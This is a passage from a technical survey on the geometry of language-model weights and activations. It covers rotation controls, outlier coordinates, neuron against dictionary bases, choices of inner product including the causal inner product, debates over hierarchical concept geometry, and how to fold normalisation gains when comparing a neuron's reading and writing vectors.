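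*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) got rid of the outliers with three changes: Muon, an optimiser whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes; a single gain in each normalisation layer; and learned matrices next to the embedding and unembedding. In 1.4-billion-parameter models, excess kurtosis was 0.04 with all three changes and 1,818.56 with standard Adam training. Models that used Muon but not all three changes had values between 67 and 1,575. Some residual-stream coordinates will therefore probably stand out in a standard pretrained language model, even though its architecture would work just as well without these outliers.

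### Rotating weights and comparing networks

The random-rotation control also works on weights. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, applied it to the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. Each filter is a weight vector that can be displayed as a small picture, and many are recognisable as edge detectors. After they mixed the filters with a random rotation, hardly any sign of edge detectors remained. Measures that ignore rotations, such as the distance after Procrustes alignment, cannot distinguish the original filters from the rotated ones.

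Khosla and Williams also wanted to know whether different networks settle on similar neurons. Their soft-matching score pairs neurons in one network with neurons in another and allows fractional pairings:

$$s = \max_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, r_{ij}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between neuron i in one network and neuron j in the other, over a set of images. The weights $P_{ij}$ can't be negative, and all neurons in the same network receive the same total weight. For networks of equal size, s is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

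They rotated one network's activations by $Q^{\alpha}$, where Q is a random rotation and α rises from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation), and recomputed the score s as α increased. The score declined gradually, whereas it would have stayed flat if the networks had learned the same geometry with arbitrary axes. This happened in early and late layers, and for networks with different random seeds, architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

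The best pairing will have some positive correlations even after a full rotation, so the score at α = 0 isn't evidence by itself. The decline in the score as the rotation increases shows that neurons agree across these image classifiers more than random directions would, but not that they agree closely. Language models might behave differently.

Directions other than the axes can also be special, such as the ones the unembedding reads from the residual stream. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) took the value vectors that attention heads average across tokens and rotated them 10 degrees towards these directions. This raised the loss 64 times as much as random rotations of the same size did. Yet when Oskin built fixed rotations into the stream before training, 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. The model depends on how its directions relate to one another, not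 on how they relate to the axes.

### Neurons, learned features or computed directions

A privileged axis isn't necessarily interpretable, which is why many researchers switched from neurons to SAE features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work was unfair to neurons because it compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP's output, which are residual-stream coordinates. Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons themselves.

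Researchers looked for small sets of units, called circuits, that explain how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. A circuit is faithful if the model still prefers the correct verb when all other units are fixed at their average activations. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates. With a better method for estimating each unit's importance, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, making neurons as sparse a basis as SAE features.

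Arora and colleagues also examined how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Suppressing the group related to Texas made the model name the capitals of other states. They acknowledge that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

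Some learned features align with single neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for transcoder features whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single neuron. Across 13 public transcoders, these made up a substantial fraction of the active features in late layers. The remaining features varied more between training runs. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in a wide network, but at that value the neuron's direction accounts for only about half of the feature vector's squared length.

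The best evidence for learned dictionaries comes from an experiment with human participants. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues collected 16,835 responses from 481 people. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images matched the first set. They did better with dictionary units than with neurons in both ResNet50 and VGG16, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 only when the units came from a dictionary, so the basis also affected the comparison between networks.

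Colin and colleagues attribute that reversal to ResNet50's features being less aligned with its neurons. They measured alignment with a sparsity score for each dictionary vector v:

$$H(v) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \|v\|_1 / \|v\|_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

Here p is the number of neurons, $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and $\|v\|_2$ is the ordinary length. The score is 1 for a vector along one neuron axis and 0 for a vector whose entries are all equal. A random direction in a wide layer scores about 0.2, so that score is not evidence of alignment.

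These results are compatible. A small set of neurons can control a behaviour even if each neuron also responds to unrelated things and is therefore hard for a person to interpret. The studies also used different kinds of network and different dictionaries. For comparing weights in a language model, neurons are a sensible place to start because they are exact parts of the network, whereas a learned dictionary only approximates the network and can change when retrained.

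A third option is to compute the basis from the network's own interactions. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) first whiten each layer's activations, dropping directions with almost no variance and rescaling the others to equal variance. They then rotate the axes to align with the right singular vectors of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to the current activations.

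This procedure gives the same directions, apart from signs and ties, whatever invertible matrix is applied to the original activations. Whitening removes all of the matrix's effect except a rotation, and the singular vectors rotate along with the activations. In a modular-addition transformer and a CIFAR-10 classifier, the resulting features interacted more sparsely than principal components did, but in GPT-2 small and a small model trained on children's stories, they were no more interpretable. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which may not hold for language models.

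### Measures taken across coordinates

Kurtosis, Pearson correlation and rank correlation all treat a vector's coordinates as a statistical sample, but rotation affects them differently. The table gives typical values for two vectors of width 1280, before and after applying the same random rotation to both. Before rotation, both vectors have the value 20 at the same coordinate, and their other entries are independent normal draws with standard deviation 1.

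| Measure | Original axes | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis of each vector | 74 | 3 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rank correlation | 0.00 | 0.23 |

A shared rotation can't change the cosine, so passing this control is no evidence that a cosine is meaningful. In the example, the cosine of 0.24 is more than eight standard deviations above zero for random vectors of this width, but a single outlying coordinate produces all of it. Removing that coordinate brings the cosine down to about zero.

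A random rotation makes both vectors nearly perpendicular to the all-ones direction, so their Pearson correlation becomes almost equal to their cosine. If the correlation changes noticeably, its original value depended on the vectors' mean coordinates. If a LayerNorm model still has its centring step, the rotations used for this control should all keep the all-ones direction fixed.

The rank correlation rises because the rotation spreads the shared outlier over all the coordinates. A rotation can create a correlation as well as remove one, so an analyst should look for both.

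Almost any wide vector has a kurtosis near 3 after a random rotation. Individual vectors vary around this value with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{24/d}$, or 0.14 at width 1280, so a kurtosis of 3.2 in one weight vector is weak evidence of special axes. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't establish that the axes are arbitrary either, because, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, it could also occur if the features' own activations follow a normal distribution.

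The meaning of a fall in kurtosis depends on what the coordinates represent. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports that a fixed rotation in Llama-3.2-3B reduced excess kurtosis from 222.17 to −0.06 for the neuron activations that enter the MLP's output matrix, and from 24.41 to −0.02 for the inputs to the query, key and value matrices. The heavy tails in the MLP are consistent with only a few neurons being strongly active at a time, and the fall doesn't make that sparsity an artefact. The attention inputs come from the residual stream, where a rotated copy of the model could compute the same outputs without the outliers.

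## Choosing an inner product for comparing directions

Once the gains and centring are folded into the weights, no rotation of the residual stream changes the cosine between two of its vectors. That makes the cosine well defined, but the ordinary dot product is still only one of many possible inner products. A general one uses a metric, a symmetric matrix G with positive eigenvalues:

$$\langle u, v \rangle_G = u^{\top} G v$$

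The corresponding cosine, $\cos_G(u, v)$, is this product divided by the lengths of u and v, where a vector's length is the square root of its product with itself.

The ordinary cosine uses G = I. Changing the basis from x to Dx and then taking the ordinary cosine between writing vectors gives the same result as using G = DᵀD in the original basis. Every metric can be written as DᵀD for some D, so choosing a metric means deciding how much to stretch each direction before measuring angles.

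### Four common options

In the table, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the activations over some text, $\Sigma_\gamma$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary, and m is the average of the set of vectors that u and v come from. The metric for reading vectors must be the inverse of the metric for writing vectors.

| Option | Product of two writing vectors | Product of two reading vectors | Changes of basis that preserve it |
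|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | $u^{\top} v$ | $u^{\top} v$ | Rotations |
| Mean-centred | $(u-m)^{\top}(v-m)$ | $(u-m)^{\top}(v-m)$ | Rotations |
| Whitened by activations | $u^{\top} \Sigma_x^{-1} v$ | $u^{\top} \Sigma_x v$ | All invertible matrices |
| Whitened by unembedding | $u^{\top} \Sigma_\gamma v$ | $u^{\top} \Sigma_\gamma^{-1} v$ | All invertible matrices |

The raw inner product requires no data and no further decisions. But it gives a step of length 1 the same importance in every direction, even if the activations vary a lot along one direction and hardly at all along another.

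Mean-centring removes what all the vectors in a set have in common, whereas Pearson correlation centres each vector separately. *Fusion Embedding* (2026), a paper on searching across text, images, video and audio, reports an average cosine of 0.946 between the text embeddings of different captions. In a large set of equal-length vectors with that average cosine, about 95% of the squared length lies along the shared mean. Subtracting the mean and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation raised the share of searches with a correct result in the top ten from 0.475 to 0.590. The gain was smaller, from 0.593 to 0.626, with an input format that had already lowered the average cosine to between 0.61 and 0.64. The experiment changed centring and scaling together, so either could have helped. Scaling each coordinate separately also depends on the choice of axes, unlike whitening with the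 full covariance.

Centring unembedding vectors makes sense because adding the same vector to all of them changes every logit by the same amount, which doesn't affect the model's probabilities. This reasoning doesn't apply to the writing vectors of neurons, because their shared component can change what later layers compute.

After whitening by activations, the cosine between two reading vectors is the Pearson correlation between the two neurons' inputs, because $r_1^{\top} \Sigma_x r_2$ is the covariance of $r_1 \cdot x$ and $r_2 \cdot x$ over the text. Suppose two coordinates of x each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. As reading vectors, they have a whitened cosine of +0.8, because they tend to respond to the same text. As writing vectors, they have a whitened cosine of −0.8, because whitening shrinks the component they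 share along (1, 1), where the activations vary a lot, and stretches their opposite components along (1, −1), where the activations vary little.

This option requires running the model, so it loses one advantage of working from weights, and the result depends on the text used. The version for writing vectors also divides by the smallest variances, which are hard to estimate well.

Whitening by the unembedding can be computed from the model's weights alone. The inner product of two neurons' writing vectors is then the covariance, across the vocabulary, of the logits they add directly. It therefore measures whether the neurons promote the same tokens, but ignores their effects through later layers.

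### When training doesn't determine the cosine

Recommender systems provide a simple case in which cosines can be meaningless. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied models that take a matrix X, recording which users consumed which items, and approximate it by $XAB^{\top}$. The rows of B are the item embeddings, and people often use the cosine between two rows as a measure of how similar the items are. Steck and colleagues compared two training objectives:

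$$\|X - XAB^{\top}\|^2 + \lambda \|AB^{\top}\|^2$$

$$\|X - XAB^{\top}\|^2 + \lambda \left(\|XA\|^2 + \|B\|^2\right)$$

Here λ sets the strength of the regularisation, the penalty on large weights. The first objective depends on A and B only through their product. Replacing A by AD and B by BD⁻¹, where D is any invertible diagonal matrix, therefore leaves the objective unchanged but changes the cosines between items. The second objective penalises A and B separately, so only rotations leave it unchanged, and they don't affect cosines.

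For example, suppose that a model with two items has learned

$$AB^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each item embedding in this table gives exactly this product for a suitable choice of A. The table omits a factor of 1/√2 that all the embeddings share.

| Embedding of item 1 | Embedding of item 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, −0.1) | +0.98 |
| (0.95, 0.32) | (0.95, −0.32) | +0.80 |
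| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| (1.11, 10) | (1.11, −10) | −0.98 |

Steck and colleagues proved that when the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items zero. They also trained 50-dimensional embeddings on simulated data with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. With the first objective, three reasonable choices of D gave very different patterns of item similarity. The second objective gave only one pattern, but Steck and colleagues left open whether it is the best measure of similarity in practice.

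The matrices inside an attention head also affect the scores only through their product. Weight decay, a common penalty on the size of each weight, acts on them separately, much like the second objective. This could help explain why Kim found the paired attention matrices in public checkpoints to be roughly balanced in size. Steck and colleagues still expect cosines to be at least as unreliable in deep models, because the kind of regularisation may vary between layers.

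*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replied that the training objective is at fault. If training forces every item embedding to have length 1, it rules out most rescalings because they would change those lengths. Normalising after training doesn't help, because the cosine already divides by the lengths.

Bouhsine's proof that requiring vectors to have length 1 rules out every rescaling of the coordinates has a gap. The unit vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first coordinates by 0.71 and their second by 1.22 gives (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), which still have length 1 but a cosine of −0.5. Such exceptions disappear when a collection has many vectors pointing in varied directions, so the argument works for realistic collections. It supports using cosines for models such as CLIP, which matches images to captions and normalises its embeddings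 during training. Standard transformers don't require their weight vectors to have length 1, so the argument doesn't cover them.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed choosing the metric according to what the directions mean. They started from the last step of a language model, where the probability of token y after context x is

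$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\right)$$

Here λ(x) is the final vector that represents the context, and γ(y) is the token's unembedding vector. The probabilities stay the same if we replace γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β and λ(x) by A⁻ᵀλ(x), for any invertible matrix A and any vector β. The two matrices cancel, as they do for reading and writing vectors, and β adds the same amount to every logit. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so Park and colleagues concluded that training doesn't single out an inner product.

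This overstates the freedom to choose coordinates in a complete transformer, where normalisation allows only rotations once the gains are folded into the neighbouring weights. Rotations preserve cosines, so the raw cosine between two unembedding vectors is well defined, but it could still be a poor measure of how concepts are related.

Park and colleagues define a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same, as when male changes to female. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently of each other. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of English or French with male or female, but the changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not. A causal inner product is one that makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

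To find one, they assumed that the value of one concept for a randomly chosen word tells us nothing about a separable concept. For example, learning that a word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let the columns of C be the directions of d mutually separable concepts, scaled to length 1 under the metric M. Park and colleagues proved that

$$M^{-1} = C C^{\top}, \qquad C^{\top} \Sigma_\gamma^{-1} C = K$$

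where K is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The theory doesn't determine K, and they said that they had no principle for choosing it. Setting K = I gives the formula that most later work uses:

$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^{\top} \Sigma_\gamma^{-1} v$$

Whitening the unembedding vectors (multiplying each by $\Sigma_\gamma^{-1/2}$) and then taking ordinary dot products gives the same result. Any change of basis $A$ also changes $\Sigma_\gamma$, and the two effects cancel, so the result doesn't depend on $A$.

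The choice of K affects the relative lengths of concept vectors. If w and z represent separable concepts, they are orthogonal for every K. But the cosine between w and w + z is 0.71 if w and z have equal length, and 0.32 if z is three times as long as w. The theory therefore implies a cosine of zero between separable concepts, but intermediate values depend partly on convention.

The causal inner product also converts reading directions into writing directions. The direction to add to the context vector to promote a concept is $\lambda_W = \Sigma_\gamma^{-1} \gamma_W$, where $\gamma_W$ is the average difference between the unembedding vectors of word pairs such as "king" and "queen". In LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, adding the male-to-female direction to the context vector for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. Across 15 test contexts, the same direction raised the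 logit of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the logit of "King" relative to "king".

Park and colleagues then measured the causal inner products between 27 concepts. Most separable pairs were nearly orthogonal, while related concepts, such as verb forms or pairs of languages, had larger values. The ordinary inner product did almost as well in LLaMA-2, but it gave high cosines between the change from frequent to infrequent words and many concepts that should have been separable from it. In Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product reflected the relationships between concepts.

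The gain from whitening therefore depends on the model. Park and colleagues also said they had not addressed model parameters or intermediate-layer activations. Using their metric to compare neurons halfway through a network assumes that directions there mean the same thing as they do at the output.

### Does the geometry depend on meaning?

Park, Choe and colleagues later made stronger claims about the whitened space in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024). They estimated vectors in Gemma for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They reported that related categories form simplices (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four) and that hierarchies appear as right angles. For example, the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal".

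Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024) that both patterns are trivial in high-dimensional spaces. They ran the original code on emotion words and on categories of unrelated words, and found similar right angles and simplices. They also found the patterns for animal categories after replacing the trained unembedding matrix with a random one.

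They illustrated the argument with a model that has six tokens, a to f, and a residual stream of width 6. Whitening makes the six token vectors orthogonal, and we can scale each to length 1. We can then invent a hierarchy in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

Golechha and colleagues represented "blegg" by the sum a + b + c, but that doesn't quite work. Its dot product with a − (a + b + c) is 1 − 3 = −2, not zero. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025), in slides on the hierarchy paper, give the missing condition: the dot product of a category's vector with each of its tokens must equal the vector's squared length. This turns the sum into an average, $\ell_{\text{blegg}} = (a + b + c)/3$, and the predicted right angles then appear:

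$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{nant}}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

$$(\ell_{\text{blegg}} - \ell_{\text{rube}}) \cdot (\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{nant}}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

The example also leaves out centring. Six centred vectors span at most five dimensions, and after whitening, the cosine between any two is −0.2 rather than 0. All three equations still hold, because a, b and c all have the same dot product with their average.

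#### When the width is at least the vocabulary size

If the vectors for k tokens are linearly independent, which requires a width of at least k, centring and whitening give every pair of tokens a cosine of exactly −1/(k − 1), whether the matrix is trained or random. The objection is therefore decisive in this case, because the whitened geometry contains no information about what the model has learned.

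#### When the width is smaller

Real language models have far more tokens than dimensions. LLaMA-2 has about 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, and Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and a width of 2,048. Whitening can't make all of these vectors orthogonal, but it does fix their average overlap. If the whitened vectors have equal lengths, the root mean square cosine between different tokens is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k - n}{n\,(k - 1)}}$$

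where n is the width. This gives 0.0146 for LLaMA-2 and 0.0220 for Gemma-2B, compared with 0.0156 and 0.0221 for random directions. Two typical tokens will therefore be nearly orthogonal after whitening, whatever the model has learned. But whitening doesn't determine which pairs have the larger cosines, and this pattern can carry information.

The right angles in a hierarchy need a separate explanation, because the vector for a parent category such as "animal" appears on both sides of the comparison. Suppose we estimate the parent's vector as the average of 100 random token vectors, and a child category's vector as the average of 25 others. The parent is nearly orthogonal to the child, but its cosine with the difference, child minus parent, is about −0.45 because the parent is subtracted. If the child's 25 tokens are instead among the parent's 100, the expected cosine is 0. So in random data,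 the right angle comes from the overlap between the two lists of tokens, and high dimension alone isn't enough to produce it.

The original authors' new controls fit this calculation. Kiho Park agreed in an online reply that the first experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and described three that a revised version of the paper includes:

- With randomly chosen parents, the right angles disappeared.
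- With shuffled unembedding vectors, they remained, as long as each child's tokens were also among its parent's.
- With shuffled vectors and separate sets of tokens for estimating parent and child, they disappeared again. The real vectors passed this test and stayed orthogonal.

The last control is the best evidence that the hierarchy result reflects meaning. It also shows that the original right angles were not good evidence by themselves, which supports Golechha and colleagues' main criticism.

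#### Joy, sadness and simplices

Golechha and colleagues considered it a warning sign that joy looked orthogonal to sadness, because they expected opposites to point in opposite directions. Park replied that their plot had not used an estimated vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated from their word lists, the cosine was 0.22, which is about ten standard deviations above the mean of zero for random directions in 2,048 dimensions. Park also argued that joy and sadness needn't be anticorrelated, since some contexts, such as a text about feelings, could make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. Golechha and colleagues remained concerned about what this means for steering a model.

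The simplices are weaker evidence than the right angles. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, so finding one provides almost no evidence. Park replied that the theory predicts something more specific, that the tokens of each category cluster at that category's vertex. He acknowledged that they are somewhat dispersed in practice.

Even a real hierarchy in the geometry can arise without a special mechanism for representing hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observed that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other more often. They proved that word vectors built from such statistics separate broad categories in earlier principal components and finer ones in later components. For a small tree of organisms, the second component separates plants from animals, and the next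 two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. They found this pattern in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors and in word2vec, a much simpler model that learns from word co-occurrence.

### Tests across languages

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to eight Germanic and Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each of the 28 pairs of languages, they averaged the differences between the unembedding vectors of translated words to get a direction. Most pairs of directions that had no language in common were nearly orthogonal.

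Two directions that share a language need a different baseline. If all eight languages had orthogonal vectors of equal length, the cosine between English-to-French and German-to-French would be 0.5, because both differences contain the French vector. Of the 378 pairs of directions, 168 share a language, so a large cosine in one of those pairs is not by itself evidence of a special relationship.

Marinov and colleagues conceded that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce near-orthogonality, so they looked at which pairs deviated from it. The deviations followed known relationships between languages. This is a better use of the whitened geometry, since whitening fixes the average overlap but not which pairs overlap more. However, some deviations reflect spelling rather than meaning. Directions involving German overlapped with the direction for capital letters, probably because German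 capitalises all nouns.

They also reported that the languages in each family form a simplex orthogonal to the direction for the whole family. They didn't report shuffled or untrained controls for this result, and each family's word set includes the words of its languages, so the result could come from that overlap. Adding the language directions to the context vector shifted the logits as expected but gave only limited control over the generated text.

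A more direct test is whether the metric helps with a task. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tried to transfer concept directions from one language to another within a model. They compared Procrustes alignment, which finds the best rotation between the two sets of vectors, with a version that whitens the vectors before the rotation and reverses the whitening afterwards. As a control, they repeated the whitening with a fake covariance matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors.

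Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat plain Procrustes alignment 50.3% of the time and fake whitening beat it 51.0% of the time, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.95). The directions of the unembedding covariance therefore had no measurable effect in this setup.

This is weak evidence against the causal inner product itself, for two reasons. Acharya and colleagues seem to have multiplied activation vectors by $\Sigma_\gamma^{-1/2}$, which is the rule for unembedding vectors. Under Park and colleagues' transformation, activations require $\Sigma_\gamma^{1/2}$, which stretches the directions that $\Sigma_\gamma^{-1/2}$ shrinks. The test also added 0.1 times the identity matrix to each covariance, which weakens the whitening in directions where the covariance's eigenvalues are much smaller than 0.1. Real and fake whitening each changed the average score by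 only about 0.001.

Acharya and colleagues report another result in the same paper that fits the theory better. Concept directions computed from activations lay mostly where the unembedding vectors vary little. This held in all 17 models relative to an even spread over directions, and in 13 of them relative to random vectors. In the four models they tested for this, concept directions computed from unembedding vectors lay mostly where those vectors vary a lot. The formula $\lambda_W = \Sigma_\gamma^{-1} \gamma_W$ predicts a difference of this kind, because it divides each component of the unembedding direction by the variance along that component. An ordinary cosine between the two kinds of direction could therefore be small even when both represent the same concept.

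## Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Comparing a neuron's reading vector with its writing vector is the most direct way to test whether the neuron amplifies a direction in the residual stream or removes it. If both vectors use the same coordinates, no change of basis can reverse the sign of their dot product. The vectors in a model file usually use different coordinates, because a neuron writes directly to the stream but reads it only after a normalisation step has rescaled each coordinate. An analyst therefore has to convert the reading vector before computing a cosine. Gated neurons also have two reading vectors to choose from.

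### Folding the gains into the reading vector

Let k be the reading vector in the model file, γ the gains of the normalisation step just before the MLP, and σ the root mean square of the stream's coordinates. With RMSNorm, the neuron's input is

$$k \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sigma}\right) = \frac{(\gamma \odot k) \cdot x}{\sigma}$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The true reading vector is therefore γ ⊙ k. Dividing by σ changes the size of the input but not its sign.

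Folding can reverse the sign of the cosine. Suppose that the gains are (0.2, 1) and the writing vector is (1, 1):

| Version | Reading vector | Dot product with (1, 1) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | +0.32 |
| Folded | (0.2, −0.5) | −0.3 | −0.39 |

The folded sign is correct. If the stream is (1, 1), normalising leaves it unchanged, the gains turn it into (0.2, 1), and the dot product with the stored reading vector is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The neuron's input is therefore negative when its own writing direction is present in the stream, even though the dot product of the stored reading and writing vectors is positive.

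Each coordinate contributes $k_i w_i$ to the stored dot product and $\gamma_i k_i w_i$ to the folded one. If all the gains are positive, folding can reverse the dot product's sign only if some contributions are positive and others negative. In a wide network, folding is unlikely to change the cosine much if the gains are unrelated to the vectors. For example, at width 768, if the gains' standard deviation is half their mean, folding changes a cosine of 0.30 to 0.27, give or take 0.02.

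The risk is greater when a few coordinates dominate. In the earlier example, two vectors of width 1280 had a cosine of 0.24 because of a single outlying coordinate. A gain of 0.1 on that coordinate and 1 elsewhere would lower the cosine to about 0.03.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates, so the true reading vector has its own mean removed:

$$r = \gamma \odot k - \overline{(\gamma \odot k)}\,\mathbf{1}$$

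The order of the two steps matters. With gains (2, 1, 1) and a stored vector of (1, 1, 1), multiplying by the gains first gives (2, 1, 1), and subtracting the mean then leaves (0.67, −0.33, −0.33). Subtracting the mean first would give the zero vector, which would wrongly imply that the stream has no effect on the neuron. LayerNorm's learned shift doesn't affect the cosine because it only changes the neuron's bias.

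The writing vector needs centring too, as in any comparison of writing vectors in a LayerNorm model. If the reading vector is already centred, centring the writing vector can't change the sign of the cosine, but it can change its size considerably. For example, with equal gains, the reading vector (3, 2, 1) and the writing vector (1, 2, 3) have a cosine of −0.38 if only the reading vector is centred and −1 if both are.

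Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, folded the gains and centred both kinds of vector before computing cosines. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) does the same for every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, and *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) does it for the attention heads of CLIP. The required steps depend on the model. In this table, C means subtracting a vector's mean coordinate from each of its coordinates, and w is the writing vector in the model file.

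| Normalisation | Examples | Reading vector | Writing vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm with gains | GPT-2, Pythia | C(γ ⊙ k) | Cw |
| LayerNorm without gains | OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B | Ck | Cw |
| RMSNorm before the MLP | Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | γ ⊙ k | w |
| RMSNorm before and after the MLP | Gemma 2 | γ ⊙ k | γ′ ⊙ w |

Gemma 2 normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so a second set of gains, γ′, applies to the writing vector. The model's weight files store each gain minus 1, so an analyst has to add 1 to the stored values before folding them into the weights.

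### Gated neurons and arbitrary signs

Most current language models use gated neurons, usually the SwiGLU kind, which *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes as the default. In these neurons, the nonlinear function that acts on the gate input $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ is

$$\text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the normalised stream, and the same gains apply to both reading vectors. Swish(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is very negative, with a minimum of −0.28 near z = −1.3. The gate mostly sets how strongly the neuron responds, while the sign of the linear input $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its writing vector.

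Flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. But it reverses two of the three cosines between the neuron's vectors, as in this example from OLMo-7B:

| Version | cos(gate, in) | cos(gate, out) | cos(in, out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stored | −0.72 | +0.72 | −0.85 |
| Both signs flipped | +0.72 | −0.72 | −0.85 |

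Only the sign of cos(in, out) describes what the neuron does. Flipping the gate vector isn't an option, since Swish(−z) is not −Swish(z).

A signed average of cos(gate, out) or cos(gate, in) over a layer is therefore meaningless. If every neuron in a layer had a cos(gate, out) of either +0.3 or −0.3, flipping neurons could give almost any average between those values without changing the network's outputs. Random initialisation makes both signs equally likely, so the average will usually be near zero however strongly the vectors are related.

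*What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports this pattern in the first MLP layer of one model. The cosines between gate and linear input vectors had a standard deviation of 0.24, and both signs were equally common. Neurons with a more positive cosine tended to have higher average activations, and their writing vectors tended to lean further in one particular direction. Flipping a neuron reverses all three quantities, so its average contribution stays the same. As a result, 2,080 of the 2,688 neurons pushed the stream in the same direction. A signed average of any one quantity would not show this.

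Gerstner and Schütze avoid the problem by using the absolute value of the two arbitrary cosines. But absolute values have a baseline above zero: for random directions, the median is about $0.67/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.012 at width 3072. Another solution is to flip every neuron whose cos(gate, in) is negative, which gives cos(gate, out) a definite sign. That sign becomes unreliable when cos(gate, in) is close to zero, as it is for most neurons. Gerstner and Schütze use a version of this rule to separate neurons that promote tokens from those that suppress them, and they warn that it is not very trustworthy.

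### Six classes of gated neuron

Gerstner and Schütze sorted the neurons of 12 models, from the Gemma 2, Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen2.5 and Yi families, into six classes. They counted a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value was above 0.5. The last column gives each class's share of OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons.

| Class | cos(in, out) | Size of cos(gate, out) | Effect when the gate is open | Share |
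|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Detects a direction and adds more of it | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Does the same, if a separate condition holds | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | Detects a direction and removes some of it | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | Does the same, if a separate condition holds | 3.5% |
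| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, in proportion to the linear input | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Writes a direction that it doesn't read | 54.6% |

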